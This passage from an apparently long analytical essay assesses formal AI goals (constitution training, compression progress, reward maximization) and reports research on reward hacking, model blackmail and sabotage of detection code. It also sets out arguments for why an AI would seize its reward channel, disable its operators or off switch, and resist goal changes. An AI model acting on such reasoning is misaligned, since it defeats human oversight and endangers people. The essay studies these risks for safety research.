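Examples of good behaviour helped only a little unless they included good reasons. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set while using less than a twenty-eighth as much data, even though the model only discussed a dilemma that a person faced. The quality of these conversations mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

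Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the test score without improving results on separate, broader audits. This is risky because developers would lose the test's warning while most of the problem remained. The model trained on advice did better on the audits too.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in tests on a smaller model the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think that when a model's safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about hostile AI. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Model Spec Midtraining*, on Anthropic's research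 blog, also reports that teaching a model its specification improves how later alignment training generalizes.

The results are encouraging, but they come from one company's models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain why the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed reward. After the training, models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

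Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training data can generalize much better than other data even if the usual result is poor. Lindsey, who works on the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's models, adds that it is getting harder to check what a model has learned by reading its written reasoning, because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote that most current language models seemed fairly well aligned to him, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

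### Do formal tests apply to trained systems?

Marklund and colleagues argue that their bound on how much a designer must specify also covers objectives a system learns from data or a constitution, because the bound counts information in any form. A constitution is short, but it can refer to what the model has already learned about human values from other text. That knowledge helps only if training makes the model act on it.

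Training a model on written principles still requires scores. To reinforce good answers, developers need a way to score them, often another AI with a checklist, and Yang and colleagues found that a model can raise its checklist score while its answers get worse. The conflicts between values that Eckersley described also remain, and the model has to settle more of them case by case.

The case against applying the tests to a trained model is that several of them examine the highest-scoring outcome, and the model may not be maximizing anything. A formula that gives 1 to whatever the model does and 0 to everything else would fit any model, but it would predict nothing about new situations. Studying the reward for the coin also wouldn't have revealed that the CoinRun network would run past it. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with motivations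 quite alien to ours can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If so, developers should study how a system behaves across the situations it will actually meet, and worry much less about a bad outcome at the extreme of some formula.

This point is strong for a chatbot that answers questions much as its training examples did. It is weaker for an agent that compares many plans and carries out the one it expects to score best, because such an agent does search for extremes. Developers are moving towards such agents as they train models on long tasks with a measure of success. The test of accepting correction applies to both kinds of system, because researchers can send a shutdown request without knowing what goal, if any, the system is pursuing.

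Developers who want to put a formal goal into a trained system need a score they can calculate often enough to train on, training situations that separate the goal from easier goals that resemble it, and a way to check which goal the system learned. Even the paperclip count easily meets only the first requirement. A network trained in a factory where running the machines always produces clips might learn to keep the machines running, and it would keep running them after the wire ran out.

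## How does compression progress fare?

Compression progress is an attractive formal goal because it rewards a system for understanding things. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats understanding data as finding a shorter description of them. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write, and anyone who knows it can record the paths of falling apples in far fewer bits. Einstein's theory saved more bits by explaining observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

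### How the reward works

Schmidhuber's learner stores everything it does and perceives. A compressor keeps looking for shorter ways to encode this history, and a separate controller chooses actions that should lead to more savings. The reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r(t+1) = C(p_t,\, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1},\, h_{t+1})$$

Here h_{t+1} is the history up to time t + 1, p_t is the old compressor, p_{t+1} is the new one, and C(p, h) is the number of bits it takes to encode h with p, including the length of p. Both compressors encode the same history, so the learner can't earn a reward just because easier data arrive.

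Suppose the old compressor finds no pattern in a history of a million bits, so it stores every bit. The learner then finds that the second half repeats the first. The new compressor needs only 500,100 bits, which are the first half and a 100-bit instruction to repeat it, so the reward is the 499,900 bits saved.

A learner gets no reward from random noise, because no compressor can shorten it. It also gets none from sitting in a dark room, because its compressor can already describe the unchanging darkness in a few bits. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which attracts a learner to noise, where the errors never stop. In 1991 he changed the reward to improvements in prediction. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes a world with red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to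 learn, and each blue box contains noise. The learner soon learns to open the next unopened red box.

Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains much of human culture. Scientists design experiments to find simple laws that compress the results. An artist or comedian combines familiar things so that the audience notices a regularity they share, which makes them shorter to describe together than separately. A listener gets bored with a song after hearing it ten times but also dislikes one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, because they can't quickly learn a new pattern from either. Schmidhuber also recalls grinning at himself in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling.

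Compression progress plausibly explains part of what people enjoy, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all of it. A writer for The New Atlantis (2009) objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting enjoy the painting itself, not the simple equations that might lie behind it.

### A drive for curiosity or the best goal for an AI?

Schmidhuber's papers mostly present compression progress as a way to make a learner curious. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that others give them, and he adds the curiosity reward to an external reward for doing so. The curiosity reward helps when external rewards are rare, since a learner that understands its world can plan better. He also sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm and "kill the cat". An earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective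 Attention* (2007), goes slightly further by postulating that intelligent agents "function or should function" in this way.

The stronger claim comes from reports of a talk Schmidhuber gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Arbital, he proposed that gain in compression was the "best and most moral utility function" for an AI. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, gives a similar account in a later talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. But The New Atlantis covered the talk live and mentioned only intelligence, art, science and humour. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called it probably his favourite presentation and didn't mention the claim either. Brief notes can miss a remark, so Schmidhuber may well have made the claim. But the evidence for it comes mainly from his critic, and it would be unfair to treat his papers as a defence of it. The proposal is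 still worth testing as a complete goal, whoever made it.

### The encrypted stream

After the talk, Yudkowsky suggested a better way to earn the reward than doing science or making art. The system could build a device that encrypts a long, very regular stream of data, shows the system the encrypted data, and then reveals the key.

Suppose the device takes a billion 1s and encrypts them with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the system can't tell the result from noise, so its compressor stores all billion bits. Once the system has the key, the compressor can store just the key, a decryption program and a note that the message is a billion 1s. The table uses assumed sizes of 10,000 bits for the program and 50 bits for the note.

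| Input | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion bits of noise | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |
| A billion plain 1s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Encrypted 1s, first round | 1,000,000,000 | 10,306 | 999,989,694 |
| Encrypted 1s, each later round | 1,000,000,000 | 306 | 999,999,694 |

The reward rises slightly after the first round because the compressor already contains the decryption program. The device then picks a new key and starts again. Noise and plain 1s are both worthless to the system, but the device produces almost a billion bits of reward by making the 1s look like noise for a while.

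Hardly any natural data could yield as much reward as the device. A compressor can always store an input as it arrived, so over its whole life a learner can't save more bits than it receives. Each later round of the device yields more than 99.9999 per cent of that maximum. Natural data yield less because some are already predictable and others are noise that no theory can compress. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 10⁵ bits a second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. Even a discovery that compressed all of this to nothing would yield no more reward than 300,000 rounds of the device, which take three and a half days at one round a second.

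Unlike a person, the system wouldn't get bored, because boredom in this theory means only that there are no more bits to save, and every new key brings a billion more to save. The device provides an endless supply of Schmidhuber's red boxes. Building it doesn't take superhuman ability, since a short program can pick a key, encrypt a file and hide the key for a minute.

### Can a different measure close the loophole?

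In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), the computer scientist Moshe Looks discusses a similar example from Steve Rayhawk, in which a program turns a secret random seed of n bits into 2n bits that look random. When the learner discovers the seed, it can store that instead of the sequence and save about n bits. Looks notes that most people would find this progress very uninteresting.

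He then shows that the saving depends on how the learner counts computing time. If time is free, the learner never needed the seed. It could have stored a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the start of the sequence, so learning the seed saves nothing. Schmidhuber also suggests a measure that charges for time, at one bit for every doubling:

$$C_{l\tau}(p, h) = C_l(p, h) + \log_2 \tau(p, h)$$

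C_l is the length of the encoding in bits, and τ is the time p takes to reproduce the history. Trying all 2ⁿ seeds then adds about n bits to the total, roughly as many as storing the seed would add. Looks finds that the gain from learning the seed is at most about log n bits, or about 20 bits when n is a million.

The same reasoning would remove the reward for the encrypted stream if the system could run the search. But a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tested a trillion trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. Any real compressor therefore has to store the billion bits until the key arrives, and by its own measure it then makes a real saving. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the principle for learners with limited computing power, and those are the learners for which it fails.

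Looks's other caveat concerns people's impatience. People tend to value a reward r that arrives after a delay t at about r/(1 + t), so their preferences can change as the reward approaches. For example, ten days ahead, someone prefers 15 units of pleasure on day 11 to 10 units on day 10, since 15/12 is more than 10/11. On day 10 they take the 10 units, because the 15 are then worth 15/2, or 7.5. Looks concludes that people prefer experiences that limit how quickly they can consume the pleasure, even if they would get more pleasure in total by pacing themselves. This is a reason to doubt that compression progress fully explains human taste, but it doesn't affect the case of the encrypted stream, since an AI need not share this impatience.

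### Weighting the data

Looks proposes weighting the progress by the importance of the data. The reward would then be

$$R = \sum_d w(d) \times (\text{bits saved on } d)$$

where w(d) is the weight of each kind of data d. Books and human faces would get positive weights, and pseudorandom sequences would get zero. He calls this version less elegant but perhaps more practical.

A weight of zero on encrypted streams blocks the original device. The system could instead build a program that draws a million imaginary faces and uses a secret seed to place every hair and freckle. If those details take 1,000 bits per face, revealing the seed saves nearly a billion bits of data with a positive weight. The designer would have to exclude imaginary faces, then films of actors following a secret script, and so on, like the designer who kept patching the cauldron machine. Weights that excluded everything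 worthless would have to contain most of what people know about worth, so the goal would no longer be short.

Another option is to count only data that the system didn't create. But Schmidhuber wants the drive to motivate artists and experimenters, who create their data on purpose. Excluding the encryption device while allowing a physics experiment would require a criterion for what makes an experiment worthwhile. The system might also get around the rule by persuading someone else to build the device.

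### Scoring progress on a sealed test

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, restrict the data in a stricter way. They measure progress on a fixed test that the learner can't choose, alter or look at. If E(θ) is the prediction error on this test of a model with parameters θ, then the reward at step t is E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t), and the rewards over T steps add up to

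$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_T)$$

For example, if the error falls from 3.0 to 2.5, rises to 2.8 and then falls to 2.0, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. They total 1.0, the improvement from start to finish. The encryption device produces no reward here unless learning about it improves the test score. In Schmidhuber's version the history keeps growing, so each new input can add error that the learner is later rewarded for removing.

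A real test has a limited number of examples, so its score can differ from the error on the full range of cases. Mittal and Gupta prove that if this difference never exceeds Δ for any model the learner might become, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however long the learner runs.

They also show what goes wrong without these conditions:

- When they scored progress on the data the learner had chosen for itself, the total was about 29 to 30 in two settings, while the improvement on the sealed test was only about 0.7.
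- When they ignored negative rewards, a learner that kept forgetting and relearning the same thing earned 1.42 although its error had slightly increased.
- When a model trained directly on the test examples, it appeared to improve by 2.39, but its error on fresh examples rose by 1.50.
- When an attacker could repeatedly submit changes and see the exact score, the apparent gain exceeded the true one by 3.24, twice the permitted 1.64. Standard defences such as rounding the score kept the gap below the limit.

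In the main experiment, a model trained on grid puzzles from 24 learnable families and 8 families of pure noise. For each reward in the table, the same scheduling method chose what the model practised.

| Basis for choosing what to practise | Accuracy | Practice spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed test | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |
| No preference | 37.6% | 25.0% |
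| Perfect knowledge of which puzzles are learnable | 39.1% | 0% |

Schmidhuber was right that prediction error attracts a learner to noise and compression progress doesn't. But compression progress beat practising everything equally by only about one percentage point, a small benefit for the added complexity.

A sealed test makes compression progress a much more reliable measure of learning, but not a good goal for a powerful system. The total reward is limited and depends only on improving the test score. A system that could break the seal would have a reason to do so. Mittal and Gupta state that their result is not a safety guarantee and that the test may leave out things a developer cares about.

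### An agent that sets its own goals

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) asks how an agent could generate its own objectives, and lists five features of a good method. It should lead the agent to achieve a wide range of goals without cycling back to the same ones. It should favour achievable goals and move on once the agent has reached them. It should reuse calculations the agent already makes, resist self-deception, and not depend on awkward design choices such as whether hunger counts as part of the agent or part of its environment.

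He proposes expected prediction error, which scores a goal by how much better than expected its pursuit will turn out:

$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \delta_t\right] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

V_g(s) is the reward the agent would get on average by pursuing goal g from situation s, and V̂_g(s) is the agent's estimate of that reward. δ_t is the surprise at step t, which is positive when things turn out better than expected, and γ is the discount factor.

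Suppose the agent is trying to read the message in the encryption device, and success is worth 1. At first the agent expects to fail and estimates the value at 0.1. The device then reveals the key, so the true value is 1 and the score is 1 - 0.1 = 0.9. After a few rounds the agent expects the key, its estimate rises to 1, and the score falls to zero. This is an advantage over compression progress, which keeps rewarding the same trick even when the agent expects it.

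Gershman argues that the measure is hard to cheat. An agent that made everything rewarding would soon expect the rewards, so the surprise would disappear. An agent could also keep its expectations low by learning slowly, but Gershman replies that this would reduce the reward it achieves. That reply works only if slow learning lowers the achieved reward more than the expected reward. If it cuts the achieved reward V from 10 to 9 but keeps the expected reward V̂ at 4 instead of 10, the score V − V̂ rises from 0 to 5. Gershman also considers a mixture that gives some weight to V itself, which reduces the incentive to learn slowly but doesn't always remove it.

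The five features describe a good learner, but none concerns whether the goals it chooses are good for anyone else. Gershman's human examples include a man who set a record by visiting 46,495 pubs, and people with addictions who plan skilfully to get drugs. He says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm. Even a finished version would need another way to judge which goals an agent may choose.

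### What would happen to the people?

The encrypted stream shows that compression progress fails the tests of reference to the world and robustness to optimization. The score depends only on the system's own record, as it did for the agents that used the delusion box, and the highest-scoring outcome has no connection with science or art. Compression progress also fits considered judgements badly in more ordinary cases. A cruel experiment on people scores the same as a kind one if both reveal the same regularity, because the formula gives no weight to suffering.

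Even if the system protected people at first because they are so interesting, its reward for studying them would end once it had learned all it could. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Juergen Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will be fascinated by life at first and then lose interest, as anyone does with things they understand. Even before then, the system could spend its time on the encryption device instead of watching people, and the device yields nearly the maximum possible reward for every bit received.

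People would also threaten the system's reward, because they might switch it off. Schmidhuber's learner maximizes the sum of its rewards until the end of its life, and he points out that this sum accounts for the possibility of living longer. Suppose the device runs once a second and would otherwise keep running for a year, earning about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits. A 1 per cent chance that the operators will switch the system off at the start reduces its expected reward by about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is as much as it could earn from a complete record of everything one person experiences in a lifetime. The system would therefore have a strong reason to disable the switch or the operators, and its goal would give it no reason to spare them. It would resist a change of goal for the same reason.

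Schmidhuber's actual design, which adds the curiosity reward to an external one, isn't safe by default either. If a finished task earns 1 point and each saved bit earns a millionth of a point, one round of the device earns as much as 1,000 tasks. Developers can prevent this by capping the curiosity reward at a small fraction of the task reward. The system's safety then depends on the external goal, and compression progress is only a means of learning.

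Compression progress does fairly well as a training signal. A program can compare a model's predictions before and after an update, as Mittal and Gupta did thousands of times. Schmidhuber's full formula is harder to use because it re-encodes the entire history at every comparison, and he notes that practical versions have examined only parts of it. Training on the reward could also produce a system that merely likes opening red boxes. If every red box in its world contained a new pattern, its developers would see no difference between it and a system that seeks compression progress.

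## How does reward maximization fare?

A system that seeks compression progress always earns its score by saving bits, whereas the designers of a reward maximizer decide what earns a reward. They might reward a robot for stacking boxes or a program for winning at chess. Most reinforcement learning works this way, so reward maximization has been used far more than compression progress.

### Three claims about reward

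Debates about reward often conflate three claims. One is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about what rewards can express. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward (quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

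*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that different abilities associated with intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees, can arise from maximizing different rewards in different environments.

The proposal that an advanced AI should maximize reward is a further claim, and neither of these two supports it. If a reward can express any goal, it can express maximizing the number of paperclips as easily as it can express a good goal. And if maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, a badly chosen reward may produce a very capable system with a bad goal.

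### What can a reward express?

Bowling and colleagues work out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as preferences between histories (records of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the most recent step. They prove that a Markov reward can capture someone's preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, the first four of which come from standard expected utility theory.

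| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | A judge finds one verdict more just and another more merciful, and can't compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome |
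| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | A taxi firm wants the highest profit within a limit on average energy use |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Someone prefers £10 to £1 and £1 to death, but would accept no risk of death for the extra £9 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | A car should keep to the same side of the road on two stretches, but either side will do |

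No reward can capture the taxi firm's preference, even though it looks sensible. Suppose the limit is an average of 10 units of energy. A fast service earns 10 and uses 12, while a slow one earns 4 and uses 6. The firm prefers the slow service because the fast one breaks the limit. Now suppose that under either plan there is an even chance that the taxi stays parked, earning and using nothing. The fast plan then averages a profit of 5 and an energy use of 6, and the slow plan averages 2 and 3. Both are within the limit, so the firm switches to the fast plan. An expected sum of rewards cannot reproduce this switch because it would rank the two services the same way in both cases.

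The fifth condition is what makes the reward Markov. When it holds, the value u of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the rest of the history counts. Keeping left on the second stretch must earn more reward than keeping right if the car kept left on the first, and less if it kept right. But r depends only on the current step, so it can't meet both conditions.

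Adding memory fixes this. A reward that depends on which side the car chose earlier can give a point for matching it. Bowling and colleagues note that the first four conditions are always enough if the reward may depend on the entire history, though a real system may be unable to store or process that much. Memory also helps with some preferences about risk. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then picks another 0 or 1 to add to it. If its score is the average total minus more than twice the variance, it needs to remember the toss so that it can pick the opposite number and make the total always 1.

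David Abel and colleagues found another kind of preference that Markov rewards can't express. A designer might want a robot that would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one. If nobody does, a robot that would refuse and one that would accept have identical histories and earn identical rewards. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by defining goals over histories. That is reasonable in a theory of goals, but people who worry about a system's safety care how it would behave in situations that haven't come up.

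*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. It finds none that is both highly expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques. Five of the 17, including temporal logic and average reward over an endless future, can each express a task that the other four can't.

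The usual discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less, can't express some simple goals. Suppose a robot must eventually leave a room, but it doesn't matter when. If it leaves with probability ε each minute, it is certain to get out eventually as long as ε is positive. The goal therefore ranks every positive ε equally and ranks zero below them all. A discounted sum changes smoothly as ε approaches zero, so it can't drop suddenly at zero as this ranking requires. Temporal logic can express the goal because it has an operator for "eventually".

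These gaps are mostly mild. A designer can often close them with more memory, and a reward can make the right policy score highest even when it ranks the others wrongly. Completeness is the exception. Thornley's agents have no preference between runs of different lengths, and Eckersley wants a system to leave some populations unranked. No reward can express either design, so committing to reward maximization rules out two serious ideas for making AI safer.

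### Why a system might take control of its reward

Suppose designers had a magic box that displayed how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne used this thought experiment in 2022 to argue that an advanced AI would still pursue the wrong thing. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

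1. Nobody can give the AI a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward.
2. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees.
3. The AI tests them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera.
4. The reward matches the paper, so the hypothesis about the box is false.
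5. The AI now expects the most reward from controlling what the camera sees for as long as possible. People might take the paper away or switch the AI off, so it has a reason to make sure they can't.

A better measure of value would not help, because the box already measures value perfectly. Training the AI to disregard the paper is not an easy fix either. If the operators press a button to mark a false reward, the AI can hypothesize that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

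Ring and Orseau assumed that their reward-seeking agent would become confident that the delusion box worked. Cohen explains why an agent would try to find out. Suppose honest work earns 0.7 points a step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and running the test forfeits 10 points. If the AI gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, the test increases its expected reward once more than 10/(0.01 × 0.3), or about 3,300, steps remain. At a probability of one in a billion, more than about 33 billion steps would have to remain.

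The AI also has no natural stopping point. Even after it controls the camera, it can raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent, for example by building a defence against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such a system would outcompete people for energy, leaving none for growing food.

### Six assumptions

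The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen (2022) defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption about the advanced AI | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | It aims at something else, such as winning at chess, and never considers reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Its design makes it expect the worst from uncertain actions, or keeps it close to human behaviour |
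| It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended | Its world is so narrow that the intended hypothesis is much the simplest |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards, or it has stopped learning |
| If nobody can show that it couldn't take control of its reward, it probably could | It works in a sealed room with its operator, and the task ends if the seal breaks |
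| It can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible | No system ever becomes capable enough |

An agent could meet the first assumption and still not aim at reward. A commenter on Cohen's essay accepts that an advanced AI would probably form such hypotheses, but asks which goals would drive it. A monk, for example, can predict that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding without being driven to take them. Cohen answers objections of this kind with the example of an agent that plays each of a series of new video games 50 times. To do well, it must work out what earns points in each game and then pursue that. This shows that some tasks require an agent to seek reward, but not that the agent would seek it everywhere else.

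The objection matters a lot for predicting what trained systems will do, but much less for judging reward maximization as a goal, because a system that doesn't aim at reward isn't pursuing that goal. If reward maximization is safe only when systems ignore it, that counts against it as a goal.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the task. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that stores the result of a game. But an AI that does useful work in the world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the second theory adds little complexity. If that theory takes 20 more bits to state, and each bit halves its initial probability, the AI would start by giving it about one chance in a million. With the figures used above, the test becomes worthwhile after about 35 million steps, or 40 days at ten steps a second.

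Shortening the AI's horizon is the most practical way to break the argument. An agent that cares about only five more rewards can gain at most 1.5 points from controlling the camera, so it would never give up 10 points to test the idea. Cohen recommends this approach, but such an agent can't carry out long plans.

Using other AIs as guards is less promising if they also maximize reward over the long term. Cohen argues that they would accept an offer to secure everyone's reward at once. One of the podcast's hosts suggests rewarding one AI for thwarting the other. Cohen compares this to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop and hoping the balls collide every time. His reply doesn't cover other kinds of guards, such as systems with short horizons.

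Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function. The agent has no reason to rewrite that function, because the rewritten version would lead to outcomes that the current one scores badly. Cohen objects that the agent could still feed the function false inputs, as in the sheet of paper example.

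Cohen also estimates that the chance of catastrophe is at least 39 per cent. He gets this figure by adding up generous probabilities for every route to survival, including effective laws and the failure of his assumptions, which total 61 per cent. These probabilities are personal guesses about politics as much as technology. His argument about reward is much stronger and doesn't depend on them.

### Rewards that adapt to people

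In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a more flexible kind of reward. They expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human text. For example, AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for grounded rewards, which measure the results of an AI's actions. An expert who rates cake recipes by reading them may reject one that looks odd but tastes excellent, so an AI that learns from such ratings can't get far beyond the expert. A grounded reward could instead measure whether the people who ate the cake enjoyed it. Other examples are exam results, heart rate and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

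Silver and Sutton accept that maximizing one fixed signal would not give users enough control. They suggest a system with two levels. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a combination of signals, and at the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts the combination. For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version of the reward would be

$$r = w_1 \times \text{steps} + w_2 \times \text{sleep} + w_3 \times \text{heart health}$$

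If the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level lowers w₁ and raises w₂. Silver and Sutton think the same process could stop a paperclip maximizer, because signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers what would earn the most reward. The fitness agent could force its user to exercise without end, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent with the goal of good Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give good feedback. Adjusting the weights on 100 signals helps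 only if some combination is safe to maximize, and Byrnes thinks none is.

The disagreement depends on what the agent maximizes while the upper level adjusts the weights. If it maximizes the current combination, it has a reason to prevent complaints that would change the weights, just as the paperclip maker had to resist a switch to staples. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that human feedback could instead be the agent's overall objective. The agent would then accept new weights, but it would gain by controlling the feedback.

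*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* formalizes the worry that an agent could steer its own reward learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. The paper calls a learning process unriggable if the agent can't do this, and uninfluenceable if the process works by learning facts about the environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Suppose a tutor earns 10 points for teaching Spanish to a user who wants to learn it, and 4 for teaching chess to a user who wants that. It doesn't know which its user wants, and both are equally likely. If it asks honestly, it earns 7 points on average. If the user's choice sets the reward and the tutor can talk the user into choosing Spanish, it earns 10. But if the reward depends on what the user wanted before the conversation, teaching everyone Spanish earns an average of only 5, so the tutor does better to ask. Silver and Sutton's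 agent learns from reactions that it can influence, and nothing in their outline prevents it from rigging the learning process.

They could reply that a neural network would calculate the reward and could learn to penalize forced exercise. That would probably work for abuses that the network can detect and the user can report. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that such failures will return because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. His argument is less convincing when the grader is a language model that can apply an instruction such as "don't coerce anyone". But the checklist experiments showed that a model can learn to exploit that kind of grader too.

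Byrnes expects that some reward function would produce a capable and compassionate AI, and he studies human social instincts in the hope of finding it. He also distinguishes these agents, which would learn almost entirely from reward, from current language models, which get most of their habits from human writing.

### Will developers fix reward hacking along the way?

Developers already deal with reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its scoring instead of doing the intended task. In the game Coast Runners, for example, an agent drove its boat in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Developers usually respond by changing the reward or the environment and retraining the system.

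Frontier language models also hack their rewards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of mostly software tasks, METR found reward hacking in only 8 of 1,087 runs. One likely reason is that the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. So a low rate on one test is weak evidence that the rate will be low when the model knows more about how it is scored.

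Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat can also begin to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. Its researchers trained a model on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated but largely did not misbehave in other ways. The other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on what the model learns about itself from cheating, as well as on the reward.

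In the discussion under Byrnes's post, a commenter suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities. If so, commercial pressure would push them towards a solution. Byrnes agrees that the usual cycle of finding and fixing flaws should correct o3's dishonesty. He expects the cycle to fail later, when a system plans well enough to foresee the fix and hide the behaviour that would prompt it. Another commenter expects patches to work in every case developers test until developers reach one where they fail. The evidence from 2025 can't settle whether fixes will keep working, because it comes from hacking that researchers could detect.

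### Applying the tests

Reward maximization is precise and computable, since a program only has to add up the numbers it receives. Whether it fits considered judgements depends on what earns the reward. The same formula could describe a system that is rewarded for curing patients or one that is rewarded for defrauding them. If the goal is the reward signal itself, the best outcome is for the signal to stay at its maximum and be heavily guarded, regardless of what happens to people.

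That outcome also fails the test of reference to the world. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on things that the designer observes and the agent doesn't. This ties the reward more closely to the facts, but the agent still receives it as a number through a physical channel.

Capping the reward does little to make the goal robust. Suppose the cap is 1 point per step and honest work yields 0.9999. Over a billion steps, an agent that controls the reward signal still gains an extra 100,000 points. Over five steps, it gains an extra 0.0005, so the length of the horizon matters far more than the cap.

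The horizon also affects how the system responds to correction. A long-term maximizer loses all its future reward when someone switches it off, while a system that maximizes reward over only the next five steps loses almost nothing. Designers could make a long-term agent plan as if nobody would ever press the off switch, so it would have no reason to guard the switch. But Cohen points out that the agent might still build a helper to secure its reward, and the helper would keep running after the agent stopped.

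Reward maximization does best on the test of training, because developers have decades of experience with algorithms that use rewards. A system trained this way may not seek reward, so developers can use reward as a training signal without wanting it to be the system's goal. They can also keep the system's planning horizon short, though this makes it somewhat less capable. But the health and science agents that Silver and Sutton describe would have to plan over months or years, and the further ahead an agent plans, the more it gains from controlling its reward.

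## How does empowerment fare?

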